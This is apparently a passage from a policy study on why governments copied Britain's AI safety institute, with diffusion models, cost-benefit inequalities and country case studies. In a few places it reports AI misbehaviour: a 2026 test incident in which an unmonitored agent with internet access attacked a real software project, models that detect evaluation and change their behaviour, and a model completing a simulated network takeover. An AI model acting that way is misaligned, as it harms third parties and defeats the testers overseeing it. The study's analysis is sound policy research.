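- **n(i,t)** is therefore the number of earlier adopters, weighted by attention, and **d** is the strength of their influence.

The shared-cause explanation says that d is zero, and pure copying says that c is zero.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Britain has already adopted, which leaves 27 of the 28 Bletchley countries in the risk set. For simplicity, they all have the same traits (x = 0), and a is −3.5. In the copying version, every country pays full attention to every adopter (w = 1), d is 0.5 and c is 0. The number of adoptions in each half-year is the expected number, rounded.

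| Half-year | Countries yet to adopt | Earlier adopters (n) | Log-odds | Chance for each country | Expected adoptions | Adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27 | 1 | −3.0 | 4.7% | 1.3 | 1 |
| Second | 26 | 2 | −2.5 | 7.6% | 2.0 | 2 |
| Third | 24 | 4 | −1.5 | 18.2% | 4.4 | 4 |

Now suppose that no country copies another, so d is 0. If c is 0.5 and public alarm about AI rises from 1 to 2 to 4 on some scale, every other number in the table stays the same. This problem is general. If all countries pay equal attention to all adopters, n changes only over time, as s does, so a researcher who is free to choose the size of the shock in each period can always make it match the number of earlier adopters.

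Copying can be distinguished from a shared cause only if some countries pay more attention to the adopters than others do. Suppose that in the third half-year, 12 of the 24 remaining countries follow all four adopters closely and the other 12 ignore them. Copying predicts about 2.2 adoptions in the first group and 0.4 in the second, while a shared cause predicts 2.2 in each. Even if none of the 12 inattentive countries adopted, this would be fairly weak evidence for copying, because a shared cause would produce the same result about 9 per cent of the time. The attentive countries might also be allies with similar AI industries, and so could be reacting more strongly than the rest to the same shock.

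Summits make it even harder to tell copying from separate reactions. The United States announced its institute at Bletchley. South Korea and Singapore announced theirs in the month of the Seoul summit, and France and India announced national institutes shortly before the Paris summit. A summit could be a shared shock, because it gives every government a deadline and a reason to think about AI. It could also lead ministers to look more closely at countries that already have an institute. The clustering of announcements around summits fits both explanations. Japan and Australia acted between summits, but two cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

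There are too few adoptions to estimate the model properly. Berry and Berry's lottery study had 857 observations, each covering one state in one year, but only about 27 of these were adoptions. With seven variables, that is roughly four adoptions per variable, while the usual rule of thumb is ten. After Britain, only nine of the Bletchley countries founded institutes, which is barely enough for one variable, and the model above needs at least three. Dividing the record into months would not solve this, because it would add observations but no adoptions.

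Even a very large sample might not show whether governments are copying one another. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, which covers more than 700 state policies over seven decades, found that until 2000, adoption by nearby states was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy, and that political alignment has been a better predictor since. Both patterns could come from states learning from each other or from similar preferences.

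### The American institute

Documents can sometimes be better evidence than statistics, because they may show what officials knew and when. Gilardi recommends process tracing, following the decision in a single case closely enough to see what drove it. The American institute is a good candidate for this method. Rishi Sunak announced the British institute, and four days later Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Two days after that, on 1 November 2023, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American institute at Sunak's summit. The American institute could have been copied from the British one, coordinated with it or conceived independently.

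The case that the Americans copied Britain rests mainly on the order of events and the similar name. But the six days after Sunak's speech left very little time to plan a new government body, and Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) quoted a British official as saying the Americans had told Britain of their plan months earlier. If that is true, the speech cannot have been the source. The Americans could still have copied Britain's taskforce, which dated from April.

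There is better evidence that the Americans had their own reasons. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, writes that in 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with the leading AI companies to let the government test new models before release. Somebody then had to design and run the tests, and Reich describes this as the main reason for creating the institute. The government announced the commitments in July, well before Sunak's speech. Reich worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, but joined after its founding and had no direct knowledge of the negotiations.

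Official statements also describe a domestic origin. Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, welcomed the British institute but presented the American one as a way to carry out Biden's order. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) added that it would build on the long experience of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in developing standards. Stated reasons like these deserve little weight, though. The choice of Elizabeth Kelly as director is better evidence. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, she describes coming from the White House, where she had been one of the driving forces behind the order.

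The two governments also seem to have coordinated at least the timing. The British official told Bloomberg that the American announcement was meant to coincide with the summit, and an American official said the two sides had worked closely on their policy announcements. Both officials had an obvious motive to deny friction. Anand Menon, who directs a British think tank, thought the Americans had "cut across the summit" and called their timing insensitive. These accounts could all be true, because two governments can agree on a date and still compete for attention.

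I think the United States wanted to test models for its own reasons and coordinated the announcement with Britain. The origin of the name and of the idea of a separate institute is much less clear. The United States may even have influenced Britain, which probably knew about the American plan before announcing its own institute, if the British official was right. The United States is therefore a poor example of a country that followed Britain. Later adopters could also draw on two institutes with the same name, so a resemblance to the British one does not show that they copied Britain.

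Three sets of documents would probably settle most of this:

- **Dated drafts of the executive order and Commerce Department planning papers** would show when an institute first appeared in American plans. An early proposal with no mention of Britain would point to parallel invention, while one that cited the British taskforce would point to copying.
- **Records of talks between the two governments**, from Sunak's visit to Washington in June 2023 to the summit, would show whether they had planned the institutes together or had only agreed on when to announce them.
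- **British papers on turning the taskforce into an institute** would show whether ministers already knew of the American plan, and whether it affected their decision.

The answer could well be mixed. If the American papers from that summer described a testing unit at NIST under some other name, and "AI Safety Institute" appeared only after Sunak's speech, then the Americans invented the function themselves and copied the label. Interviews could also help. Berry and Berry distrusted them for studying lotteries because the officials who made the early decisions had probably left or would remember those decisions badly. But the people who planned the American institute did so only about three years ago, and many could still be asked.

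## Learning from Britain's results

If governments set up AI safety institutes because they learned from Britain, then British results must have changed their minds. Once officials have revised their beliefs, they should adopt the policy if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Let p be the chance that an institute would work, B its yearly benefit if it does, and C its yearly cost. The government should then adopt when

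p × B > C

The official in the earlier example sees a 30 per cent chance that a testing body without legal powers can get useful access to unreleased models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working institute would be worth €150 million a year and cost €75 million. The expected benefit is only €45 million, so the official advises against it. One good report from abroad raises the chance to 63 per cent and the expected benefit to about €95 million, so the official now recommends it.

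A government needs much less evidence to justify a cheap institute. If it can start with borrowed staff for €10 million, it should go ahead when the chance of success is above about 7 per cent. A small, tentative institute is therefore weak evidence that its founders had learned much.

### Mental shortcuts

A government that learned fully would collect the results of every comparable institute, including the failures. It would allow for luck and local conditions, and ask whether an existing agency could do the job with the same money. The political scientist Kurt Weyland thinks governments rarely manage this. In *Bounded Rationality and Policy Diffusion* (2007), he argued that officials care about results but judge them with the mental shortcuts that psychologists have found in people generally.

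Weyland compared pension and health reforms in Bolivia, Brazil, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru, relying heavily on interviews with people involved in the decisions. In 1981 Chile replaced most of its public pension system with private savings accounts. About ten Latin American countries passed full or partial versions of this reform in the 1990s and early 2000s. Of the five countries Weyland studied, Bolivia and El Salvador followed Chile's model most closely. Peru let private accounts compete with the public system, Costa Rica added them to a public pension, and Brazil decided against privatisation.

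Weyland explained this wave with three mental shortcuts. *Availability* leads people to give too much weight to information that is vivid and close at hand. Chile was nearby and its reform was bold, so reformers studied it and seldom looked seriously at pension systems farther away. *Representativeness* leads people to draw firm conclusions from a small sample. Chile's pension funds earned high returns in their early years, and officials elsewhere inferred that private accounts would raise savings and growth in their own countries. *Anchoring* leads people to adjust too little from their starting point, so governments changed the Chilean design less than their own circumstances seemed to require.

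Health reforms in the same five countries were more gradual and more varied than the pension reforms, and no foreign health system offered a model as simple and striking as Chile's pensions. The comparison suggests that a vivid model matters even when the government stays the same. Weyland also considered pressure from the World Bank and the wish to look modern, but thought neither explained the pension reforms well, since countries under similar pressure made quite different choices. His evidence has a weakness, because officials looking back on a decision would probably rather say that results persuaded them than that they followed a fashion.

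Chile's early results proved a poor guide. Argentina nationalised its private pension accounts in 2008, and Bolivia passed a law to do the same in 2010.

Bounded learning looks a lot like imitation, since both lead many governments to adopt one prominent model with few changes. But only bounded learning requires a result to overrate. Chile's system had run for more than a decade before its neighbours followed, whereas most governments that followed Britain had far less evidence to draw on.

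### What Britain had shown, and when

The table sets the dates on which governments announced their institutes against what the British one had shown in public by then.

| Date | Governments announcing a body | What Britain had shown | What nobody outside could yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United States | A taskforce had hired researchers quickly, and companies had promised access | Whether the companies would keep their promise |
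| February 2024 | Japan | A description of its testing methods, with a few early findings, such as how easily users could get past a model's safeguards | Whether it would test models before their release |
| April and May 2024 | Canada, Singapore, South Korea | By 20 May, results for five unnamed models, all of them highly vulnerable to simple attempts to defeat their safeguards | Whether companies would change anything as a result |
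| January 2025 | India; France, for its national institute | Detailed reports with the American institute on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, from tests done before release | How often the tests led to changes |
| November 2025 | Australia | Weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI said they had fixed after British and American testers reported them | Whether the institute could keep up with much stronger models |
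| June 2026 | Germany | Tests of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, more than 250 staff and a study in *Science* | How safely the institute ran its own tests |

Japan opened its institute in the same month that Britain published its methods, so the Japanese government had almost certainly decided to create the institute before it could study those methods.

For a body without legal powers, the most important question was whether companies would let it test models before releasing them. Politico reported in April 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, that several leading companies had still not given Britain such access. In June, Anthropic said that it had let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. By then at least six of the ten governments that followed Britain had announced a body of their own or given the role to an existing one, so they could not have been responding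 to a public record of successful access.

Other governments may have known more than was public at the time, since British officials talked to their counterparts throughout this period. But private briefings would have had to be very encouraging to outweigh the public evidence, and a government that had heard of great successes would have had good reason to mention them when it announced its own institute.

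One objection is that early adopters learned from the British design rather than from British results. They could read the founding paper, see where Britain had put the institute and what functions it had, and save months of planning. This is learning in the everyday sense, and Dolowitz and Marsh would count it as policy transfer.

In the inequality, though, a good blueprint lowers C and leaves p unchanged. If the British plans cut the cost of an institute from €75 million to €40 million, the official who sees a 30 per cent chance of success should now adopt, since €45 million is more than €40 million. That decision would be sensible, but the official would be no more confident that institutes work. The blueprint also did not show which of its features were good. In 2023, nobody knew whether the lack of legal powers would win the companies' trust or let them ignore the institute.

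The objection is partly right, because some early facts about the design were also results. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper by the main German digital industry association, credits Britain with recruiting leading researchers and experts from AI companies within eleven weeks. Other governments could have known this before the Bletchley summit, and it should have made them more optimistic about hiring, but it had little bearing on whether the tests would make anyone safer. So early adopters may well have learned from Britain how to build an institute, but their reasons for wanting one must have come mostly from elsewhere.

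### Germany and Claude Mythos

Germany was the last of the eleven to decide and had the most evidence to learn from. Its government acted only after Claude Mythos, although others had already proposed an institute. *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register by Kira, a centre that studies AI risks, called in March 2025 for an independent scientific institute "on the international model", without regulatory powers. According to Pralle and colleagues, a group of researchers proposed a broader institute that October.

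In the spring of 2026, Anthropic warned that its model Mythos could find vulnerabilities in operating systems, and held back its general release. The British institute tested the model in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Mythos was the first model to complete every step, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reported that the German government initially had no access to the model, though its cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), was in contact with Anthropic.

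*Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, from CERTAIN, a German research centre on trustworthy AI, describes the British institute as the only government body outside the United States involved in the Mythos release, and says this gave the question of a German institute "new urgency". In May KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies, sent parliament and the ministries *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), which asks for an institute to prepare for AI-supported cyberattacks. On 8 June the National Security Council, chaired by the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, decided to create one. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted it to test models like Mythos quickly.

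This looks more like learning from results than any earlier adoption does. The British success was specific and recent, and it concerned what Germany lacked. But Mythos was also a shock that could have prompted Berlin to act without Britain's example. Britain's contribution was to show that a foreign government could get to see such a model.

It is less clear that having an institute was the reason. If CERTAIN is right, eight of the ten governments that already had one played no part in the Mythos release. Excluding the United States, because Anthropic is an American company, only one of the other nine took part. A government trying to learn from Britain would ask what Britain had that Canada, Japan and France did not. The answer might be skilled testers, whom Germany could hire, or an early start and close ties to Washington, which it could not copy. An agency that is not a safety institute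 might also get access. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* cited a Bloomberg report that the EU's cybersecurity agency was to receive Mythos, though the agency would not comment.

Anyone who concluded from the one British success that Germany should have an institute was using Weyland's representativeness shortcut. Bitkom's paper comes close to doing this. In a footnote it lists nine countries with institutes, but it draws its lessons almost entirely from Britain and mentions no British failures. Bitkom also made an argument that did not depend on results. The day after the decision, Bitkom (2026) said that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France.

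The evidence that the government chose the British model is weaker than the news coverage suggests. DPA described the institute as "modelled on the British institute", but those were its own words, not the minister's. The Decoder made the same claim in its headline and attributed it to Bitkom, whose paper says that the institute *should* follow Britain. Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* (2026) called Britain only "a possible model". Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) said that the plan at the August launch was for the institute to follow international examples but take its own form to suit German needs.

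### A virtual institute

The new institute began as a "virtual" institute, with its core in two existing agencies. BSI covers security, such as protection against cyberattacks, and the Federal Network Agency covers safety, meaning dangers from the models themselves. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) described the task as pooling the state's capacity to analyse modern models, a job BSI had done until then.

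The institute formally started work in Berlin on 31 August without a photo call or ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). A government that mainly wanted prestige would probably have publicised the launch more, although the German government may also have had little to show. The Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported on 27 October that the government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding.

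The institute's mandate is the most important open question. The Security Council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has promised a second phase with more topics and more capacity, and wants the institute to assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Bitkom would limit the mandate to threats to national security and sovereignty (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation) and leave out employment, consumer protection, privacy and ethics. Wählisch contrasts this with a proposal by researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who would include privacy and ethics, along with the use of AI in areas like healthcare and policing.

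Pralle and colleagues think the institute could lose access to models because of this uncertainty. A company will share less with a scientific partner that might later become a regulator. The two agencies' own enforcement powers make the problem worse. The Federal Network Agency is central to German enforcement of the EU AI Act, and a company might fear that the agency would use confidential test results to ask the European Commission to act. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute could share general findings with both agencies but nothing about particular developers. That would be hard to arrange while the institute consists of those agencies' staff.

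The disputes over pay and legal form are one dispute. Wildberger wants "top expertise from world-leading experts", but German law generally forbids bodies that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. The British institute pays better than the rest of the civil service and has £66 million a year. Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, released only as the institute hires leading experts. It also wants the institute to be a company owned by the federal government and exempt from the pay rule.

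Pralle and colleagues also favour such a company and point to a German precedent. SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, is a state-owned company, and a 2023 law lets it decide when it has compelling reasons to pay more. It can also carry part of its budget over into the next year. SPRIND has both freedoms because of that law, not because it is a company, so a new company without a similar law would have the same trouble hiring. If Germany took this route, it would be pursuing Britain's aim through a German legal model.

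### Lessons adopted and lessons proposed

Most of the lessons Germany supposedly learned from Britain are still proposals. The last column of this table gives a judgement on whether a careful reader could have drawn each lesson in 2023, before the institute had any results.

| Lesson | Urged by | German position by late October 2026 | Could have been drawn in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have no regulatory powers | Kira, Bitkom | Adopted | Yes |
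| Work with institutes abroad | Bitkom | Adopted; exchanges under way with Britain, France and the EU AI Office | Yes |
| Stay close to central government | Pralle and colleagues | Adopted for the first phase, in Berlin; open for the second | Yes |
| Keep testers apart from regulators | Bitkom, Pralle and colleagues | Not followed in the first phase | Yes |
| Pay enough to compete for experts | Bitkom, Pralle and colleagues | Undecided | Partly, from the taskforce's hiring |
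| Win access through excellent research | Bitkom | Top experts promised, but no long-term staffing plan | No |
| Decide in advance who acts on a dangerous finding | Wählisch | No public commitment known | Partly |
| Monitor tests and restrict what agents can reach | Wählisch | No public commitment known | No |

The three lessons Germany has adopted were all available in 2023. It has not yet decided on those that depend on what Britain has done since. So British results may have helped persuade Germany to have an institute, but they have had little visible effect on its design so far. This could change quickly, since the government has postponed the expensive decisions rather than rejected the British answers. German officials also have direct access to British experience. The programme for AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026), a panel in Berlin in September,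 listed a deputy director from the British institute alongside senior officials from both German agencies.

Some of the advice deserves less weight because of who gives it. OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), another entry in the lobbying register, shows the company campaigning for a German institute and offering its experience from abroad. Bitkom's members include nearly all the large international technology companies. Companies that expect their models to be tested have an obvious interest in a tester without legal powers, though they may still be right that such a tester gets better access.

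### Counting the failures

Countries learning from Britain should count its failures as well as its successes. Wählisch describes one that comes from depending on voluntary access. If the institute criticises a company too harshly, the company may cooperate less next time. Companies can also mention government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was adequate. Pralle and colleagues note that, according to recent reporting, even the British institute may struggle to get access to models before release.

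The testing incident of July 2026, in which an AI agent attacked a real software project, was a different kind of failure. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them. Its staff discovered the attack, and the institute disclosed it and began changing its testing practices. It has since said that no harm resulted. In *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute*, Kahn (2026) argued that the institute needed far more scrutiny but acknowledged that it plays an important role worldwide in assessing AI.

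The incident adds a term to the cost of an institute. If q is the yearly chance of a serious accident during testing and H is the harm it would do, a government should adopt when

p × B > C + q × H

Suppose H is €500 million, again an invented number, and the incident raises an official's estimate of q from 1 to 5 per cent. The total cost then rises from €80 million to €100 million. An official who puts the chance of success at 63 per cent, which makes the expected benefit about €95 million, should now advise against an institute. If monitoring and tighter limits on internet access would bring q back to 1 per cent for €5 million a year, the total would fall to €85 million and the institute would be worthwhile again. A government that learned from the incident would therefore probably change how it tests rather than stop testing.

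Germany had a good opportunity to do this, because the incident happened between its decision in June and its launch in August. Wählisch urged it to adopt strict controls on external access, continuous monitoring and independent reviews of serious incidents. According to Fame Systems, the digital ministry cited recent AI safety incidents at the launch as evidence that people could lose control of capable models. That is a reason to have an institute, but the British incident was also a warning about how to run one. If the second phase includes the controls Wählisch proposed, and officials cite the British incident as the reason, that will be better evidence of learning than anything Germany has done so far.

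## Imitation when nobody knows what works

Most early followers had no British test results to learn from. They may have copied Britain because nobody yet knew how to test a frontier model and Britain at least seemed to have a plan, which would make this a case of mimetic isomorphism.

DiMaggio and Powell stated the idea as testable hypotheses. They proposed that the less certain an organisation is that its methods will produce the results it wants, the more it will imitate organisations it sees as successful. They expected ambiguous goals to have the same effect, and they expected organisations in a field to become alike faster when few alternative models are visible. A government that imitates can also pick different models for different jobs. In one of their examples, Japan's government in the late nineteenth century sent officials to study the courts, army and police in France, the navy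 and postal system in Britain, and banking in the United States.

### An unsettled method and a vague goal

Frontier-model testing met both conditions in 2023 and 2024. The methods were uncertain because testers could not say how far a result would hold outside the test. A model that can break into a practice network in a quarter of its attempts will still fail ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time, so ten failures do not rule out a dangerous ability. More attempts would reduce this uncertainty, but a hacker with better tools or cleverer instructions might get the same model to succeed. Nor did anyone know how well success on a practice network predicted success against a real company with people defending it.

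The goals were ambiguous too. The British institute would neither regulate companies nor declare a model safe, so it could not measure its success by the models it had blocked or approved. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments and companies agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks. CFG called designing these thresholds an open technical problem. It also noted that the governments creating institutes had all promised to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and that each could decide what this meant and how its institute should work.

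In early 2024, governments had little to copy besides the British institute. The American institute was only starting to hire, and the EU's AI Office was tied to a law that other governments did not have. The British institute also looked successful. CFG reported anecdotally that some AI companies had chosen to work with it because it did the best work, not because it was first.

Every government faced this uncertainty, though, and most did not found an institute. The hypothesis is therefore more useful for predicting how closely adopters copied than which governments adopted. If it holds, adopters with little experience of testing AI should have stayed closer to the British design than those with their own methods.

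The uncertainty about what works has also lasted. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) does not solve the problem. Late adopters such as Australia may therefore have had almost as much reason to imitate as Japan did.

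### How regulatory agencies spread

The best earlier evidence on how one kind of public body spreads between countries comes from *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies* (Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernandez i Marin, 2011), which covers 15 sectors, from electricity to food safety, in 48 countries between 1966 and 2007. The countries were the 30 members of the OECD, mostly rich democracies, and 19 Latin American states, with Mexico in both groups. The data therefore include Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, but not Singapore.

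The Bulgarian economist Атанасов (Atanasov) describes the study by Jordana and colleagues in *Актуално емпирично изследване върху процеса на регулаторната агенцификация в света*. They treated each combination of a country and a sector as one case, for a total of 720. For each case, they recorded the year in which it first had a regulatory agency, meaning a distinct organisation, outside the ministries, that concentrated on regulation. An agency responsible for several sectors counted once for each, so there were fewer organisations than cases with an agency.

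On this count, governments created an average of 4.3 agencies a year from 1966 to 1989, 22.9 a year from 1990 to 2002, and 7.1 a year from 2003 to 2007. By 2007, 73 per cent of the cases had an agency. Governments merged, renamed and restructured many agencies but almost never closed one outright.

Jordana and colleagues then asked which earlier agencies made a new one more likely. A government deciding whether to create an electricity regulator might follow electricity regulators abroad, other regulators at home, agencies of any kind in countries that were its trading partners or belonged to the same organisations, or agencies in related sectors. They put all these influences into a regression similar to the one Berry and Berry used for lotteries, along with each country's wealth, population and number of institutions able to block a policy change.

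Agencies in the same sector abroad had the strongest influence. A new agency was about 40 times as likely to appear in the sector where agencies were most common abroad as in the sector where they were least common. The equivalent ratio for agencies already present in the same country was about 10. Both ratios compare extremes, so one more foreign agency had a far smaller effect. A country's wealth mattered when the regression left out earlier agencies, but not over the whole period once it included them.

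The influences also changed over time. Before 1990, governments responded to agencies in the countries they traded with. During the boom, shared membership of the OECD or the EU became a better predictor than trade. After 2002, existing agencies had no detectable effect, whether they were in the same sector abroad or in other sectors at home. The same explanation may therefore not fit both Japan in February 2024 and Germany in June 2026, though both count as followers of Britain.

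AI safety institutes have spread quickly by this standard. During the boom, governments created about 1.5 regulatory agencies per sector each year. Ten governments followed Britain in creating an AI safety institute in the 31 months to June 2026, or nearly four a year. The comparison is rough, because the figure for agencies is an average over 15 sectors, and some of them had faster bursts. A testing body without powers is also much easier to create than a regulator, which usually needs a law.

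The study shows whom governments followed, but not why. Foreign electricity regulators can supply evidence, prestige, or trained staff who move between countries. An earlier version, *The Global Diffusion of Regulatory Agencies* (2009), said the autonomous agency had become the "appropriate model" of governance, which sounds more like a norm than a response to uncertainty. Gilardi (2005) made a stronger claim about motives, concluding that the symbolic properties of independent regulators in Europe had mattered more than their functions in persuading governments to adopt them. That is evidence of emulation, in which governments adopt a model to gain standing. A government worried about its own ignorance might create the same agency, and counting agencies cannot distinguish the two motives.

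### Four institutes compared with Britain's

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada announced their institutes within seven months of the Bletchley summit, when the uncertainty was greatest. Britain had put testing, research and information-sharing in a new body inside a ministry, and the table compares the four countries' designs with that one.

| Country | Reasons officials gave | Name | Host | Tasks |
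|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Growing international concern about AI safety; cooperation with the British and American institutes | The English words "AI Safety Institute", spelled out in Japanese script | An agency for promoting information technology | Working out how to evaluate models, studying standards, international coordination |
| Singapore | Filling gaps in the science of AI safety; informing its own AI policy | "AI Safety Institute", given to an existing research centre | A university | Testing models, safe design and deployment, tracing AI-generated content |
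| South Korea | Managing the risks of AI; helping Korean companies compete | "AI Safety Research Institute", in Korean | A state telecommunications laboratory | Evaluation, research, policy and international cooperation |
| Canada | Understanding the risks of advanced AI; using the country's strength in research | "Canadian AI Safety Institute" | A ministry | Mainly research, through two outside organisations |

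Japan fits the mimetic explanation best. Japanese has an ordinary word for safety, but the government transliterated the English name, which made the connection to Britain and America obvious. Japan also acted before Britain had many results to show. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the plan in December 2023, about seven weeks after the Bletchley summit.

Japan drew on the United States as well as Britain. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, notes that Japan modelled its AI guidelines on a risk-management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Japan took the idea of an institute from one or both countries and much of its approach to standards from the United States, somewhat as its officials had once looked to both the British navy and American banks.

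Japan also seems to have left out the hardest part, testing the models. CFG listed tests before and after release among the British and American institutes' tasks, but for the Japanese institute it listed work on how to design and carry out evaluations. In September 2024 the Japanese institute published guides on how to evaluate and red-team AI systems. One might expect a government copying Britain purely out of uncertainty to promise the same tests of unreleased models. Japan's choice suggests that officials knew what they could not yet do, or that they mainly wanted a counterpart for the British and American institutes to talk to.

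Japan's institute also has a domestic explanation. Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and led its Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The government had just asked companies to test their models, so an institute was a natural next step. But the Hiroshima process explains the government's interest in testing much better than it explains the institute's English name.

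Singapore is the clearest case of relabelling. In 2022 the government gave the Digital Trust Centre a S$50 million grant to research "trust technologies", such as ways for organisations to share data without revealing private information. In May 2024 it designated the same centre as its AI safety institute. The centre kept its host, and its director had an existing organisation to work with.

Its work does seem to have changed. By September 2024, CFG listed the centre's tasks as testing models, designing and deploying them safely, and making clear where AI-generated content comes from, all very different from data sharing. In 2025, Singapore's institute led a joint exercise in which several countries tested models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili. The exercise was substantial and filled a gap in the British programme.

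It is less clear that the new title caused the change. Singapore had published a framework for governing AI in 2019 and launched AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems, in 2022. The officials behind those projects could have moved the centre towards model testing without calling it an institute. The title probably did more for the centre's foreign partnerships, since a body called a Digital Trust Centre would have struggled to explain why it should lead an international test of AI models. Comparing the projects the centre funded before and after May 2024 would help to show whether the title affected its work. If grants for data sharing continued as before and the testing came from other agencies, the designation changed little inside the centre.

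Singapore poses another problem for the mimetic explanation. A government that does not know how to test AI should want to borrow methods, but Singapore already had its own when it borrowed a name. This fits better with emulation, or with a practical wish to be recognisable to partners.

When South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, it stayed closer to the tasks Britain had listed a year earlier. Officials said the institute would deal with the technical limits of AI, its misuse by people and the possible loss of human control over it. South Korea's reasons were more commercial. The first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, described the institute as a place for cooperation that would help Korean companies compete abroad, and stressed that it was not a regulator.

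South Korea has good reasons of its own to separate testers from enforcers. Kim gave one of them, that companies are more likely to bring their models to a body that cannot punish them. The separation looks borrowed from Britain at first because the Korean government could have given its testers enforcement powers through the general AI law that parliament passed a month later. That law provides for the institute but leaves enforcement to the science ministry. Britain had no such law, so its government would have had to create those powers.

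Canada took the name and put the institute in a ministry, as Britain had done, but organised the work very differently. Most of the research goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, and the National Research Council, a government research organisation. This made sense for a country with many leading AI researchers outside government. The institute's C$50 million was a small part of a C$2.4 billion package announced in April 2024, most of which was for computing power for Canadian researchers and companies. Uncertainty about testing seems unlikely to have driven the package as a whole.

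These cases give some support to the prediction that less experienced governments copy more closely. Singapore had its own testing tools and borrowed little beyond the name. Canada had strong researchers and built its institute around them. Japan and South Korea had less experience of testing frontier models. South Korea reproduced most of the British tasks, but Japan, which had the least experience, did not, and one exception among four countries is a serious weakness in the evidence. All four copied the name, the easiest feature to copy, regardless of their experience.

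### When the leaders changed their names

The British and American institutes have since changed their names, which allows a second test of the theory. Governments that copied them, whether out of uncertainty or to gain standing, should have been tempted to rename their own institutes too.

Britain acted first when its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain's 2023 plans had included bias, so this narrowed the institute's mission.

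The institute continued much of its other work, including testing safeguards and studying how humans might lose control of AI. In July 2025 it launched a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, which is among the topics most closely associated with "AI safety". Canada's institute joined as a partner without changing its own name, which suggests that the researchers still had shared interests despite the change in vocabulary.

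The American change was larger. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He accused earlier officials of using national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. It would also assess AI from rival countries, look for hidden weaknesses in it, and oppose foreign rules that the government thought too burdensome for American companies. That September it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

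The new name did not last either, and by November 2026 the centre was called CAISSI. The administration's request for time to assess models before release should have made the centre more important, but Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) reported on 9 November that it had no leader and was moving closer to the White House. According to Euronews' German and Spanish editions, the centre had also stopped publishing reports. Critics feared that it might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. By then, a government looking for a successful organisation to copy would have had good reason to look elsewhere.

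Few governments followed either change. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada seem to have kept "safety". Germany used both words in its institute's English name, and the Network of institutes eventually dropped "safety" from its title. Australia even chose the name "AI Safety Institute" in November 2025, after both founders had abandoned it.

These choices are evidence against the idea that governments were simply copying whatever the leaders did. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the four older institutes decided separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government copying the leaders had a 50 per cent chance of keeping its old name, and a government with its own reasons had a 90 per cent chance. If the four decisions were independent, four unchanged names are about ten times as likely under the second explanation:

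(0.9 ÷ 0.5)⁴ ≈ 10.5

If all four governments were waiting to see what the others would do, their decisions are closer to one observation than to four, and the ratio is only 1.8. This is Galton's problem again, applied to decisions not to adopt.

Governments also had practical reasons to keep their institutes' names. Britain had moved towards security and the United States towards standards and innovation, so it was not obvious whom to follow. A new institute that changes its name also loses some of the recognition it has just gained. The French name of Canada's institute uses *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security, so the British change could not be copied in French. The German word *Sicherheit* has the same two meanings. Names are therefore a much better test of imitation in English, Korean or Japanese.

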